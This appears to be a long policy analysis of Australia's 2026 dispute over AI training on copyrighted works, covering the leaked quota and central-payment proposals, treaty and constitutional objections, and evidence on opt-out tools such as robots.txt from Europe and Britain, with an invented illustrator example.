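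The creative industries could cite a growing number of deals. In March ARIA listed agreements that Google had made with the news agency AAP, OpenAI with The Guardian and News Corp, the song generator Udio with the independent music body Merlin, and Canva with Getty Images. The three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony, had also signed with AI companies. Jonathan Dworkin of Universal compared the situation to music piracy, which he said the industry overcame because streaming services "built a better product".

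The comparison with streaming has some force, because streaming developed under strict copyright. But a streaming service without a famous singer's albums will lose customers, whereas a model can be trained to write songs without any particular singer's work. That makes individual artists much weaker in a negotiation over training. The deals also cover different uses. OpenAI's agreement with The Guardian is largely about showing its journalism in ChatGPT, and a newspaper that publishes new stories every day has something to sell that a poet with two old collections does not.

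Australian collecting societies had made less progress on licensing. APRA AMCOS complained that no major AI platform had sought a licence from it in four years. In March other rights holders told The Age that no large technology company had approached them for a deal since Rowland's October announcement. Treasury's advice that Anthropic should "continue" engaging with large rights holders implies some contact, but not that any licence had been agreed. The Copyright Agency told members in *AI and copyright* that it was developing voluntary collective licences for "other types of AI activity", such as businesses using content in AI systems. It distinguished this activity from the training that large overseas companies had already done without paying.

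Each side found support for its view in this record. Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS said that the companies were "pressuring the government" instead of negotiating. If the companies thought Parliament might soon make training free or cheap, they had good reason to delay paying for it, so talk of reform could itself have been delaying licences. The companies' supporters inferred that no set of licences could cover enough material.

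The lack of requests does not prove either point, because a company that trains in the United States and expects to win on fair use has little need of an Australian licence, however easy it is to get. A better test would be for a company that wanted to train in Australia to make serious offers to the main collecting societies and publishers and report what it could not license. There is no public record of anyone having tried this. On the evidence so far, voluntary licensing works for some large catalogues and news archives, but it is still unknown how well it would work for small rights holders or for training a general model in Australia.

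### The delegation and the open letter

Artists had a new reason for anger by the end of June. The American magazine *The Atlantic* had published a database of more than 21 million songs that had circulated among AI developers, and musicians could search it for their own names. Kylie Minogue appeared over 1,000 times and INXS 234 times. A song's presence in the database does not prove that a particular company trained on it.

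On 1 July a delegation of writers and musicians went to Parliament House. ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026) lists the didgeridoo player William Barton, the singers Mahalia Barnes and Mark Seymour, the children's author Andy Griffiths, and Holly Rankin, who had given evidence to the Senate the year before. Anna Funder, who wrote *Stasiland*, introduced herself to reporters as a "victim of crime". ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, asked the government to "hold the line it drew in October".

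The open letter *Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy* criticised the reported offer, describing the fund as the rejected exception "with a different slogan". The signatories wanted "the right to say yes or no", and payment if they said yes. They feared that a company could close a fund once it stopped being useful. They also accused AI companies of asking creators to absorb the companies' legal liability before their stock market floats, and warned that First Nations songs, stories and languages might be irreversibly taken into AI systems. An early version of the letter had over 4,000 signatures. AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026) put the number at more than 7,000 on 2 July.

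The letter asked the government to bring the companies "to the table for local licensing agreements", so it did not reject AI training outright. Many of its signatories were presumably willing to license their work if they could also refuse.

### Albanese's promise

Albanese answered on 15 July in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. "Not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs," he said. AI companies must not train on the country's creative work or journalism "without the artist's control", he said, including control of "the price and value of their work". He called anything less "theft" and said that "our laws will spell that out, plain as day".

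This went further than anything Rowland had said in October. Ruling out one exception had left many other schemes possible, but a promise that artists would control the price is hard to reconcile with a fund of fixed size or a statutory licence whose fee a tribunal could set. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin interpreted the speech as an attempt to address rights holders' concerns about both a broad carve-out and a pooled fund.

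Albanese's use of the word "control" was ambiguous. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors took it to mean that companies "must seek permission and offer payment", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Herd took it as an endorsement of commercial licensing. Both were natural readings, especially alongside the word "theft", since people do not usually have to put up a notice to stop others taking their property. But Albanese did not say "permission" or "consent" in the passage on artists, and a defender of an opt-out could argue that being able to block a use counts as control.

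Ayres was more direct that evening in his *Interview on Triple J Hack with Dave Marchese*. Marchese asked whether he could categorically rule out AI companies training on Australian copyright material without consent, and Ayres replied, "Yeah. Yes." He later said that artists had "a right to say yes or no". But when Marchese asked whether two reported proposals were ruled out, Ayres repeated that there would be no text and data mining exemption and left the question of wider licensing to Rowland's consultation.

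Albanese also said in the speech that his government was "serious about attracting frontier AI investment". He did not explain what would happen if a company refused to train in Australia on artists' terms. He argued that no country had yet given artists enough control, and that Australia could secure the strongest protection by being "active and involved". Ayres made the same case on the radio, saying that artists had "precious little protection" when companies trained abroad and would be better off if training happened in Australia under Australian law. That would be true of new models trained in Australia, but local training would not recover anything for artists from models already trained overseas, or stop companies from training more there.

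The government planned to legislate its new data centre standards in early 2027, but the speech gave no date for a copyright bill. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* noted that it was still unclear whether protecting Australian creators from offshore training would need a change in the law. In August the Melbourne lawyer Jessica Bell raised the same problem of enforcement against overseas developers, and asked whether small creators would have any real bargaining power even if companies had to seek permission.

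## September 2026: two proposals for training by default

Two months after Albanese promised artists control over their work, his government turned out to be considering letting AI companies use it by default. On Tuesday 15 September 2026 David Pocock, the senator who had publicised the industry's reported $50 billion offer, tabled screenshots of a confidential government presentation titled "AI on Australian Terms", placing them on the public parliamentary record. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that the slides contained two proposals. Both would let a company train on Australian works unless the creators had taken steps to "digitally protect" them.

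Pocock told the Senate that this "flips the protection on copyright". That is a fair description, because existing law treats an artist's silence as refusal, while either proposal would let a company train on her work unless she objected. Pocock also accused the government of saying one thing in public and proposing another in consultation. Labor answered that it was still consulting and wanted creatives to have both control and compensation. The slides also list control and compensation among their "key principles", along with certainty for everyone involved, including AI companies.

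The department's 2025 paper had already included a collective licence with an opt-out, and Pinsent Masons had said the government was exploring both opt-in and opt-out approaches. The quota was new, since none of the department's options would have let a company train on someone's work without either asking or paying.

### Payment through a central body

One proposal would pay creators through either a central administrator or an extended collective licence, EconoTimes reported. An AI company would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights holders' organisations for access to a whole category of material, such as music or text, including works by non-members. The company would have to leave out any digitally protected work. The central body would then divide the money, presumably after deducting its costs.

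The choice between an administrator and an extended licence could decide whether anyone can turn the company down. A collecting society that negotiates a licence can normally reject a bad offer, as it could in the scheme Screenrights supported in 2025. An administrator might only collect an amount the government had fixed. Dino (2026), in *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, describes the proposal as making companies contribute to "a central fund for creators". That sounds closer to the fund the industry had reportedly offered in June than to a licence someone could refuse to sell.

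### A quota, then free use

The other proposal would set a licensing quota. A company would negotiate ordinary deals with rights holders until it met the quota, and could then train on all other works that had no digital protection. It would pay only the rights holders it had made deals with.

This would solve the "long tail" problem, because companies would no longer have to find the owner of every anonymous web page. It would also force them to buy at least some licences.

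A quota might push prices down. Suppose a company needs deals with 20 publishers and can choose among 200. Each publisher knows that if 20 others sign first, the company can use that publisher's unprotected books for free, so each has a reason to accept a low offer quickly. A publisher that had protected its whole catalogue would be in a much better position, because the company would still need its permission. The quota would therefore give the most bargaining power to owners who could protect their works cheaply and reliably, and individual artists are unlikely to be among them.

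### What the slides leave open

The slides don't specify the size of the quota or a duration, according to EconoTimes. Without those numbers, nobody can judge how demanding the quota would be. Five deals would be trivial for a company like OpenAI, while 5,000 might be about as difficult as complying with the present law. "Duration" could mean, for example, how long each deal must run or how long a company may keep training once it has met the quota.

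Published accounts of the slides leave other gaps:

- The quota could count deals, dollars or works. If it counted deals, a company could fill it with dozens of small, cheap ones. If it counted dollars, one agreement with a large record label might be enough.
- It could apply separately to each kind of work. Otherwise a company could sign only with music publishers and then train on every painting.
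- It could require new deals with Australian owners, or it could accept the agreements that some companies already have with international publishers.
- An artist might protect her work after a company has trained on it. The company could perhaps leave the work out of its next model, but removing its influence from a finished model is much harder.
- An artist who has sold her copyright may not be the person entitled to opt out.
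- The central body would need a method of setting fees and dividing them, and a way of finding people who had never heard of it.

The largest gap is that the slides do not fully define digital protection, which both proposals depend on. On 24 September, nine days after Pocock tabled the slides, the copyright scholar Rita Matulionyte asked in the title of a blog post what the promised legislation would look like. The government still had not released a draft on 2 November, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and copyright businesses, wrote to Albanese to object.

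### An illustrator in Newtown

Suppose an illustrator in Newtown, an inner suburb in Albanese's electorate, has 200 pictures on her website. She owns the copyright in all of them and belongs to no collecting society. An AI company wants to use them to train an image generator in a Sydney data centre. The illustrator and all figures in this example are invented.

Under current law the company needs her permission, and she could sell it a direct licence. She may already have given permission without thinking about AI, if she published the pictures under an open licence such as Creative Commons and the company follows the licence's terms.

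Suppose she wants $50 a picture, or $10,000 in total, and the company offers $1 a picture, or $200. If she refuses, she earns nothing and the company cannot lawfully copy the pictures in Sydney. If it copies them there anyway, she can sue, provided she finds out. If it copies them in Virginia, American law applies.

Joining a collecting society would not necessarily help her find a better buyer. The Copyright Agency's *AI Q&A* describes collective licences that the agency is still exploring for its members, aimed particularly at specialised fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company building an image generator may not want such a licence.

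Suppose Parliament adopts the central payment model, and AI companies together pay $20 million a year for unprotected Australian pictures. The administrator keeps 15% for its costs and divides the remaining $17 million equally among 10 million pictures. Each picture earns $1.70, so the illustrator is due $340 a year. She has no say in the price, and she gets the money only if the administrator finds her or she registers. If the administrator pays according to past sales instead, a famous illustrator might get thousands of dollars and she might get almost nothing.

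Suppose the quota model requires 50 deals. The company signs all 50 with picture libraries, publishers and record labels, paying them $40 million in total. It may then copy her 200 pictures without owing her anything. She could try to get one of the 50 deals, but the company would probably prefer a library with millions of pictures, unless every deal counted equally towards the quota and she was willing to sell cheaply.

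| | Current law | Central payment model | Quota model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train on her pictures if she does nothing | Nobody in Australia, unless she has already licensed them | Companies that have paid the central body | Companies that have met the quota |
| Who sets the price | She and the company | The central body and the company, or the government | Nobody, since the use is free |
| What she gets if she does nothing (invented figures) | $0 | $340 a year, if the administrator can find her | $0 |
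| What she gets if she protects her pictures | No protection needed to refuse | $0, unless she sells a licence herself | $0, unless she sells a licence herself |

An illustrator who cares only about money does best under the central payment model. Under current law, her right to refuse earns her nothing if no one makes her an acceptable offer, so even $340 is an improvement. An illustrator who objects to AI would do best under current law, because she could keep her pictures out of training without doing anything. The quota model suits neither, because it takes away the automatic refusal and pays them nothing for it, unless they get into the quota.

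### Is it an exception with an opt-out?

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on" and said it was exactly what the government had ruled out. In an October letter to Albanese, the News Media Alliance and other groups called the proposals a broad exception "in all but name".

Rowland's 2025 objection that an exception would let developers use works "for free and without permission" also applies to the quota model. A company could use the Newtown illustrator's work without her permission and without paying her, although it would have paid other people first.

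The European Union's exception similarly allows commercial text and data mining unless rights holders have "reserved their rights", as the law firm Ashurst puts it. The quota model resembles that exception with an entry fee added. The fee could be substantial, and a defender of the model could fairly say that Europe does not make companies sign any deals before they start. But the fee changes what the company pays and does nothing for an artist outside the quota, so Cash was right about this proposal.

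Her description fits the central payment model less well, because companies would pay for what they used. If a collecting society could reject a company's offer, the model would be a form of extended collective licensing. If companies could use work once they had paid a fixed amount, it would be closer to a statutory licence with an opt-out. An artist might dislike either version, but both would require companies to pay for her work.

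Rowland responded on 29 September. According to EconoTimes, she said the government was considering a broad range of approaches, favoured voluntary licensing and was not pursuing a broad text and data mining exception. A year earlier she had ruled out a text and data mining exception without the qualifier "broad". If EconoTimes paraphrased her accurately, her denial had become narrower. Someone who considers the quota model a limited exception, because companies have to qualify for it and owners can block it, could accept the September statement and still support the quota.

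Her preference for voluntary licensing does not settle much either, because the deals that fill a quota would be voluntary for the people who sign them, and the illustrator would not have signed anything.

The government's better defence is that an artist who can block a use still has control. *The Battle for Data* (Biga 2026) makes this case for the European system, arguing that an opt-out lets rights holders "retain control over their work", which an unrestricted exception would not. Meta funded the research, but the argument does not depend on that. An artist who knows about the opt-out and can use it easily has some control over whether companies train on her work. It is less clear that she would have control over the price, which Albanese also promised in July. She could name a price if she blocked her work, as she can now, but otherwise someone else would set the price or there would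 be none.

### What the government wanted

In a consultation paper that September, the government said it wanted to protect creators' control and payment while encouraging companies to train models and build data centres in Australia. It warned that unclear or heavy requirements could discourage companies from building there or send projects to other countries. Public submissions closed on 9 October, a little over three weeks after Pocock tabled the slides.

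It would be difficult to do all of this at once. A larger quota would bring creators more money but also give companies more reason to go elsewhere. Biga, who favours opt-outs, rejects the usual talk of "balance" and writes that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it. In *Technically impossible*, Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology, similarly describes an exception as a transfer of value from Australian creators to AI developers, most of them overseas. He accepts that this may be worthwhile, but thinks its supporters should argue for it openly as a transfer.

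The companies argued that they could not license everything. In early October Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told a parliamentary inquiry that licensing every piece of content needed to train models in Australia was "technically impossible". Neely thinks this may be true for a large general-purpose model but not for a narrower one. He cites Trellis Data, an Australian startup that says it can build competitive models without weaker copyright protection.

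Rod Sims, who used to run the competition regulator and oversaw the code that made Google and Meta pay Australian news publishers, was less sympathetic. He said AI companies seemed unwilling to deal with "far fewer suppliers" than the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths do. The comparison works well for publishers and record labels, but less well for the open web, where the suppliers would include millions of anonymous people.

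### OpenAI's "gating problem"

OpenAI made its position public the same week. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, was meeting Australian officials, and the ABC reported on 16 September that leading AI executives had met Albanese's ministers as the row over the slides grew. O'Leary told *The Australian* that OpenAI "isn't ready" to discuss training its models locally if negotiations could not get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". She meant that copyright had to be dealt with before energy or anything else was worth discussing. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) also reported that the company wanted the law changed before it would consider training in Australia.

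Existing law allowed companies to run finished models in Australia. That week, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, reportedly to lease part of a proposed $32 billion hub in Queensland's Western Downs. Unless the law changed, people expected Anthropic to use the site to run its Claude models rather than train them.

O'Leary said that copyright stood in the way of a conversation about training, but she did not say that OpenAI would train in Australia if the government removed that obstacle, or how much it would spend. A week later, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026) reported that both companies were pressing the government to rethink its rules.

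Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He accused the companies of using their size to pressure governments out of an obligation to pay, "one country at a time". APRA AMCOS headed its statement "Four years, not one phone call and no intention to pay".

The first of these claims is too strong. Companies often make investment depend on a change in tax or planning law, and the investment is just as real. But Ormston also said he wanted AI training to happen in Australia if companies licensed the music properly. "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," he said. Accepting that offer would have shown whether OpenAI could license the music it wanted, though not whether it could license pictures or web pages.

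### The treaty objection

Foreign rights holders argued that the proposals would also break international law. The Digital Creators Coalition cited Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). Much of the argument rests on two rules in the Berne Convention, an older treaty that TRIPS largely incorporates.

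Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention provides that the enjoyment and exercise of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". A formality is a step such as registering a book or printing a notice in it. The rule spares a French novelist from filing papers in every country where someone might copy her work. Applying digital protection looks rather like a formality, because an author who fails to do it loses the power to refuse AI training.

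The best reply is that she keeps her copyright whether she applies it or not. Without it, she can still sue someone who sells prints of her pictures, and she loses only the power to stop one kind of use. Berne lets countries make exceptions for some uses without offering authors an opt-out. If Australia could lawfully adopt such an exception, it would be odd if adding an opt-out made it unlawful. Berne itself contains an opt-out in Article 10*bis*, which allows countries to let newspapers reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the author has expressly reserved the right.

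An opponent can answer that Berne's drafters wrote that opt-out for one narrow purpose and would not have needed to if countries could already attach opt-outs to anything. Still, the reply seems strong enough to shift the argument to whether the exception itself is lawful.

That depends on the three-step test in Article 9(2), which TRIPS extends to other exclusive rights. To pass, an exception must apply only in certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

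In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel used the test to rule against a United States exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel found that the exemption covered most American bars and restaurants, so it was not a special case. The quota model might have the same problem, since it would cover every kind of unprotected work and any company that met the quota.

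The second step may be harder still. AI companies already buy licences for news, music and pictures, so selling training rights is arguably becoming a normal way to exploit a work. The quota model makes this difficult to deny, because it would require companies to buy such licences before they could use everything else for free. A defender could say that owners who want to sell training rights will protect their work, so an exception for the remaining works takes few sales from anyone. This is plausible for abandoned web pages, though less so for an illustrator who would gladly sell a licence but has never heard of digital protection.

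Payment matters most at the third step. One example in the record of the 1967 conference that adopted the test is a business making a fairly large number of photocopies. This copying might not cause unreasonable prejudice if the law provided for fair payment. The central payment model could rely on that example, but the quota model could not for artists outside the quota.

Defenders of opt-outs gained some support on 3 November from an adviser to the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) concluded that the three-step test did not call for a different interpretation of the European exception when applied to AI training. He found that the exception covered a special case, did not conflict with normal exploitation and caused no unreasonable prejudice. But he also thought that the questions about training were hypothetical in the case before the court and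 therefore inadmissible. His opinion does not bind the judges and has no legal force in Australia, though it makes it harder to claim that every opt-out exception plainly breaks the treaties.

Even a successful treaty argument would not directly help the Newtown illustrator. Berne requires Australia to protect authors from other member countries but leaves it largely free to decide how to treat works that originate in Australia. Parliament could in theory require only Australians to opt out. That would be politically absurd, and it would not give AI companies what they want, since most works in a large dataset are foreign.

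The treaties could also reduce what she received. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund for Australians alone would breach the American trade agreement's rule on equal treatment. Nobody has said that the central body would pay only Australians. If the invented $17 million had to cover a billion pictures from around the world instead of 10 million Australian ones, the illustrator's $340 would fall to $3.40 unless companies paid far more.

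Only governments can bring a case under these treaties, and they may choose not to. The coalition says the American government opposed an Indian proposal for a statutory AI licence. The technology industry opposed it too, so this is not clear evidence that the government would bring a case on behalf of artists. The United States has also kept its exemption for bars and restaurants despite losing a case over it in 2000.

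A challenge in an Australian court would more likely rest on the constitution, which allows the federal Parliament to acquire property only "on just terms". Sims raised the possibility that overseas rights holders could sue on this ground. In the nearest precedent, from 1993, the High Court held that Parliament had not acquired anyone's property by letting people tape music at home. However, it struck down the accompanying levy on blank tapes because the levy was a tax that Parliament had not passed in a separate law. Rights holders could try to distinguish that case by arguing that AI companies, unlike home tapers, would benefit commercially from the change. The levy ruling might also matter if the government wanted AI companies to pay into a central fund.

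## What opting out requires, and how it has worked in Europe and Britain

The September 2026 slides do not fully define digital protection, so ministers could still recognise existing tools or create a new one. The European Union wrote an opt-out into law in 2019 and is still deciding which tools should count. Britain proposed an opt-out in December 2024 and backed away from it in March 2026.

### Ways to refuse

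The best-known tool is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. It lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that follow links and download pages, should stay out of. For example, a site owner might use it to ask GPTBot, an OpenAI crawler, not to enter. Only the person who runs the site can change the file, and it applies across that site but nowhere else. It can't stop a crawler, which can ignore it or never open it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that site owners also have to keep track of which crawlers exist in order to exclude them.

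Blocking a crawler can make a site harder to find when a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products. *terms.txt* (2026), a paper that proposes a replacement for robots.txt, cites the internet company Cloudflare's view that a small site has to choose between allowing AI training and being hard to find.

A second option is a machine-readable notice in the code of a web page or inside an image file. Like robots.txt, it is only a request and does not block copying. Adding a page notice, such as the "NoAI" tag, requires control of the page. An artist can add a file notice to a single picture herself, and it may stay with the picture when someone copies it. The technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, in *Copyright & AI* (2026), objects that people can alter this hidden data, that it is routinely stripped out, and that it does not reliably show who owns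 a work. The industry has an interest in criticising tools it would have to obey, but the point about stripping is easy to check, since a screenshot of a picture contains none of the original file's data.

An artist could also add her pictures to a central register. A developer would then compare every image in its dataset with the register and discard the matches. This is the only tool that could find a picture on a website the artist had never heard of, though heavy cropping might defeat it. Someone would have to run the register, check that people owned what they registered, and make developers use it. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) asks the European Commission to develop an EU register of opt-outs. CommonsDB, a European pilot for sharing copyright information, held its final conference in September 2026 (McCarthy, *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, 2026).

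Access barriers are the only tools that block copying. A website can require visitors to log in, pay or solve a puzzle before it sends them a picture, or it can block particular internet addresses. Kim and colleagues note that AI now solves the puzzles easily and that bots can switch addresses. A login is stronger, but an illustrator who puts her portfolio behind one also hides it from art directors who might hire her. In Australia, section 116AN of the *Copyright Act 1968* also lets copyright owners sue people who get around technological access controls. A robots.txt file probably would not qualify, since it doesn't control access.

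### Following one picture

The invented Newtown illustrator has 200 pictures on her website. Suppose one of them, a drawing of a terrace house, also appears in five other places.

| Where the copy is | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Her own website | The illustrator, if her web host allows it | Use robots.txt, a notice or a login |
| A social platform | Mainly the platform | Block crawlers, or offer users a training opt-out |
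| The website of a café that hired her | The café | Use robots.txt or a notice, if she asks |
| A fan's blog | The blogger | Take the drawing down, if she finds it |
| A printed magazine | The publisher, before printing | Print a notice |
| A dataset collected years ago | Whoever holds a copy of the dataset | Delete the drawing |

She fully controls only the first copy, and even there she can only affect future copying.

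An artist who posts her work on a social platform may already have given permission for AI training. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that users grant platforms a licence to their posts when they sign up, and that this licence may include a right to train AI. Reddit, for example, has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Some platforms let people opt out, but the report warns that this is not always straightforward. Artists already face this problem under Australian law, and a new statutory opt-out would not necessarily override a licence they had granted.

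The café is easier to deal with because she can ask the owner to block AI crawlers and make that a condition of future contracts. She has no contract with the fan. She could ask the fan to take the drawing down, but she has to find it first, and by then other people may have copied it from the blog.

The magazine is an example of art that the word "digital" fits poorly. A developer can buy a copy and scan it, as Anthropic did with large numbers of printed books. European law calls for machine-readable refusals only for works online, so a printed notice might be enough in Europe. The Australian slides do not explain how anyone would digitally protect a drawing on paper.

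Whether an illustrator can still withdraw a drawing from an old dataset depends on how the collector built it. The British report distinguishes Common Crawl, which stores copies of web pages, from LAION's datasets, which pair descriptions with links to images stored elsewhere. A developer using a list of links has to download the drawing again, so the illustrator could still prevent that by taking the drawing down or putting it behind a login. Neither step would remove a copy that Common Crawl had already stored. Morrow argues that once a company has finished training a model on the drawing, undoing that would mean rebuilding the model from scratch.

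In October 2026, 23 British creators' organisations asked the Australian government to reject an opt-out, partly because of this problem. The Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) cites LAION-5B, a dataset of almost 6 billion images, and calls opting out every work and every further copy an "insurmountable, if not impossible, task". The size of the dataset exaggerates the burden on one artist, who has to opt out only her own pictures. But the alliance is right about further copies, because she does not control most of them.

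A law could reduce this problem by making a refusal cover every copy of a work. Developers would then have to recognise the terrace house on the fan's blog, which would probably require a register and image matching. If a refusal covered only a particular copy, developers could get around hers by using the one on the blog. The known slides don't specify which approach would apply, and this may matter more to artists than which tool the government chooses.

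### Whether crawlers obey

The best evidence on robots.txt comes from Duke University in the United States, where Kim and colleagues recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025. They studied 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. They also tracked how often bots opened the file on sites where it didn't change.

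Bots complied less with stricter rules, which is bad news for artists, because telling a crawler to stay away from pages is stricter than asking it to slow down. Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, complied most. Ordinary search crawlers were among those that complied least, and AI data scrapers fell in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely opened the file. Some of the apparent non-compliance may have come from other bots posing as well-known crawlers.

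The study is large but has fairly little data on the best-known AI developers. Across all 36 sites, GPTBot made 1,225 visits and Anthropic's ClaudeBot made 684. About 58% of all visits came from people or programs that did not match any known bot. Some of these may have been collecting training data under a false or generic name, but it is hard to estimate how many.

Kim and colleagues summarise a smaller study with more encouraging results. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited the researchers' site, six came from companies that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six did. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler, Bytespider, ignored the file. This suggests that a well-known company's public promise is some indication of how its crawler will behave, though the study covered only six such crawlers on one site. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also cites research finding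 that major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, while few websites had adopted newer signals such as NoAI.

Website owners began using robots.txt against AI crawlers quite suddenly. According to *terms.txt*, these restrictions were almost nonexistent in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the datasets that researchers examined and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The figures are old and the share has probably risen since. Still, most of the text had no restriction a year after ChatGPT and its rivals had become famous. An opt-out law would treat all the owners of that text as having agreed, though presumably some did not mind while others did not know about robots.txt or could not edit the file.

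These findings should apply fairly well to Australian websites, because the same crawlers visit sites all over the world, but the legal consequences could be different. Robots.txt is not legally binding in itself, so the operators of crawlers in the Duke study could often ignore it at little risk. If an Australian law made it an infringement to train on protected work, large companies training in Australia would have a stronger reason to obey robots.txt. The law would have much less effect on anonymous scrapers, or on companies that copied and trained overseas.

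### Europe's opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies and other users copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining without paying. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online work, according to extracts published by W3C (2025), a web standards organisation. Rights holders cannot opt out of a separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions.

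The directive does not define "machine-readable", and courts have disagreed about what it means. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court held that rights holders did not have to use any particular technical standard, but that automated systems had to be able to detect and process the refusal. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted an ordinary written policy on a public web page. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* notes that neither case was about AI training.

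A German case is closer to the illustrator's situation. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after it downloaded one of his photos from a stock agency's website while building a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The site's terms prohibited automated downloading and scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that those terms could count as a machine-readable refusal because language models can understand ordinary text.

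The appeal court ruled for LAION again in December 2025 and rejected that suggestion. It held that a program must be able to interpret a refusal and act on it automatically. It judged the terms by the technology available in 2021, when LAION copied the photo. The terms also did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether they covered it. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

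This ruling leaves open whether the same terms would work today, when language models can read them easily. LAION copied the photo to check whether its description was accurate, not to train a model. Still, the outcome should worry artists who rely on someone else's website to opt out for them, because the agency had prohibited scraping in plain words and this did not protect Kneschke's photo.

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, but its decision may settle some of these questions. The court's adviser Szpunar, who found that the exception generally covers AI training, also considered chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. He thought bypassing a paywall would make the access unlawful, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If the judges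 agree, access barriers will have legal as well as practical force in Europe.

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to identify and respect refusals, including by using state-of-the-art technology. Companies that sign a voluntary Code of Practice also promise that their crawlers will respect robots.txt, as the Commission told the European Parliament (2026). They must respect other suitable signals too under the Code, if standards organisations adopt them or an EU process identifies them. The robots.txt promise may already help the Newtown illustrator a little, because a company that has set up its crawler to obey robots.txt in Europe has little reason to change it for Australian sites.

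The search for other signals has gone slowly. The Commission opened a consultation on 1 December 2025, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It plans to publish a list of agreed tools and review it at least every two years. But participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission delayed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project, which considers none of the seven tools under discussion fit for purpose. Creative Commons, which has very different interests, also told the Commission in October that there was no agreed standard and that existing tools were not respected. The claim that they were not respected goes further than the crawler studies, which found that some companies did obey.

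The AI Act does little to help a small artist find out whether a company used her work. Morrow writes that the Act requires companies to disclose only the top 10% of training data. In practice this means the web domains that supplied the most material, which are unlikely to include the site of an illustrator with 200 pictures.

European data protection authorities have drafted guidance telling AI developers to avoid sites that use robots.txt or similar tools to block scraping, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The guidance concerns personal data, so it would help a portrait photographer more than someone who draws houses.

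In their October letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance and other groups wrote that experience in the EU shows that opt-outs "don't work in practice", but they gave no figures. The court cases and consultations show that, seven years after the directive, a European artist still cannot be sure which kinds of notice count. They do not show that the opt-out has failed completely, because they do not measure how many works it has kept out of training. Australian artists would face the same uncertainty about notices if Parliament passed an opt-out without listing the accepted tools. Australia could avoid some of it by agreeing on the list first and giving artists time to use the tools before training began.

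### Britain's retreat

Britain is a closer comparison for Australia because it also has no broad exception for AI training. In December 2024 its government consulted the public on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad data mining exception, or creating an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. The government preferred the last.

The British government's consultation received 11,520 responses. Only 3% supported the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, while the government reports that 10% wanted to leave the law alone. Most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so these percentages don't measure public opinion. They do show that the opt-out had little support among the people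 the government expected to use it. Many of them thought it would be impractical and would let AI companies learn from their work without payment to compete with them.

Some AI developers and researchers also disliked it, saying that an exception with an opt-out would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain a competitive place to train models. This objection is relevant to Australia, whose government wants its own reform to attract training. A company that expects to rely on fair use in the United States may not move to Sydney if the scheme there requires it to check for refusals and pay into a fund or meet a licensing quota.

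On 18 March 2026 the British government announced that it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. It wrote that the evidence about copyright's effect on AI development was limited, and it was uncertain whether reform would bring significant investment. It also found that technical tools did not meet all rights holders' needs and that there were problems with adoption and compliance.

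The government left the law unchanged, without choosing another option, while it gathered evidence, and promised to review how creators can control their work online. In its August reply to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said the review would cover best practice on transparency about training data. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, was still asking when the government would publish the review. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

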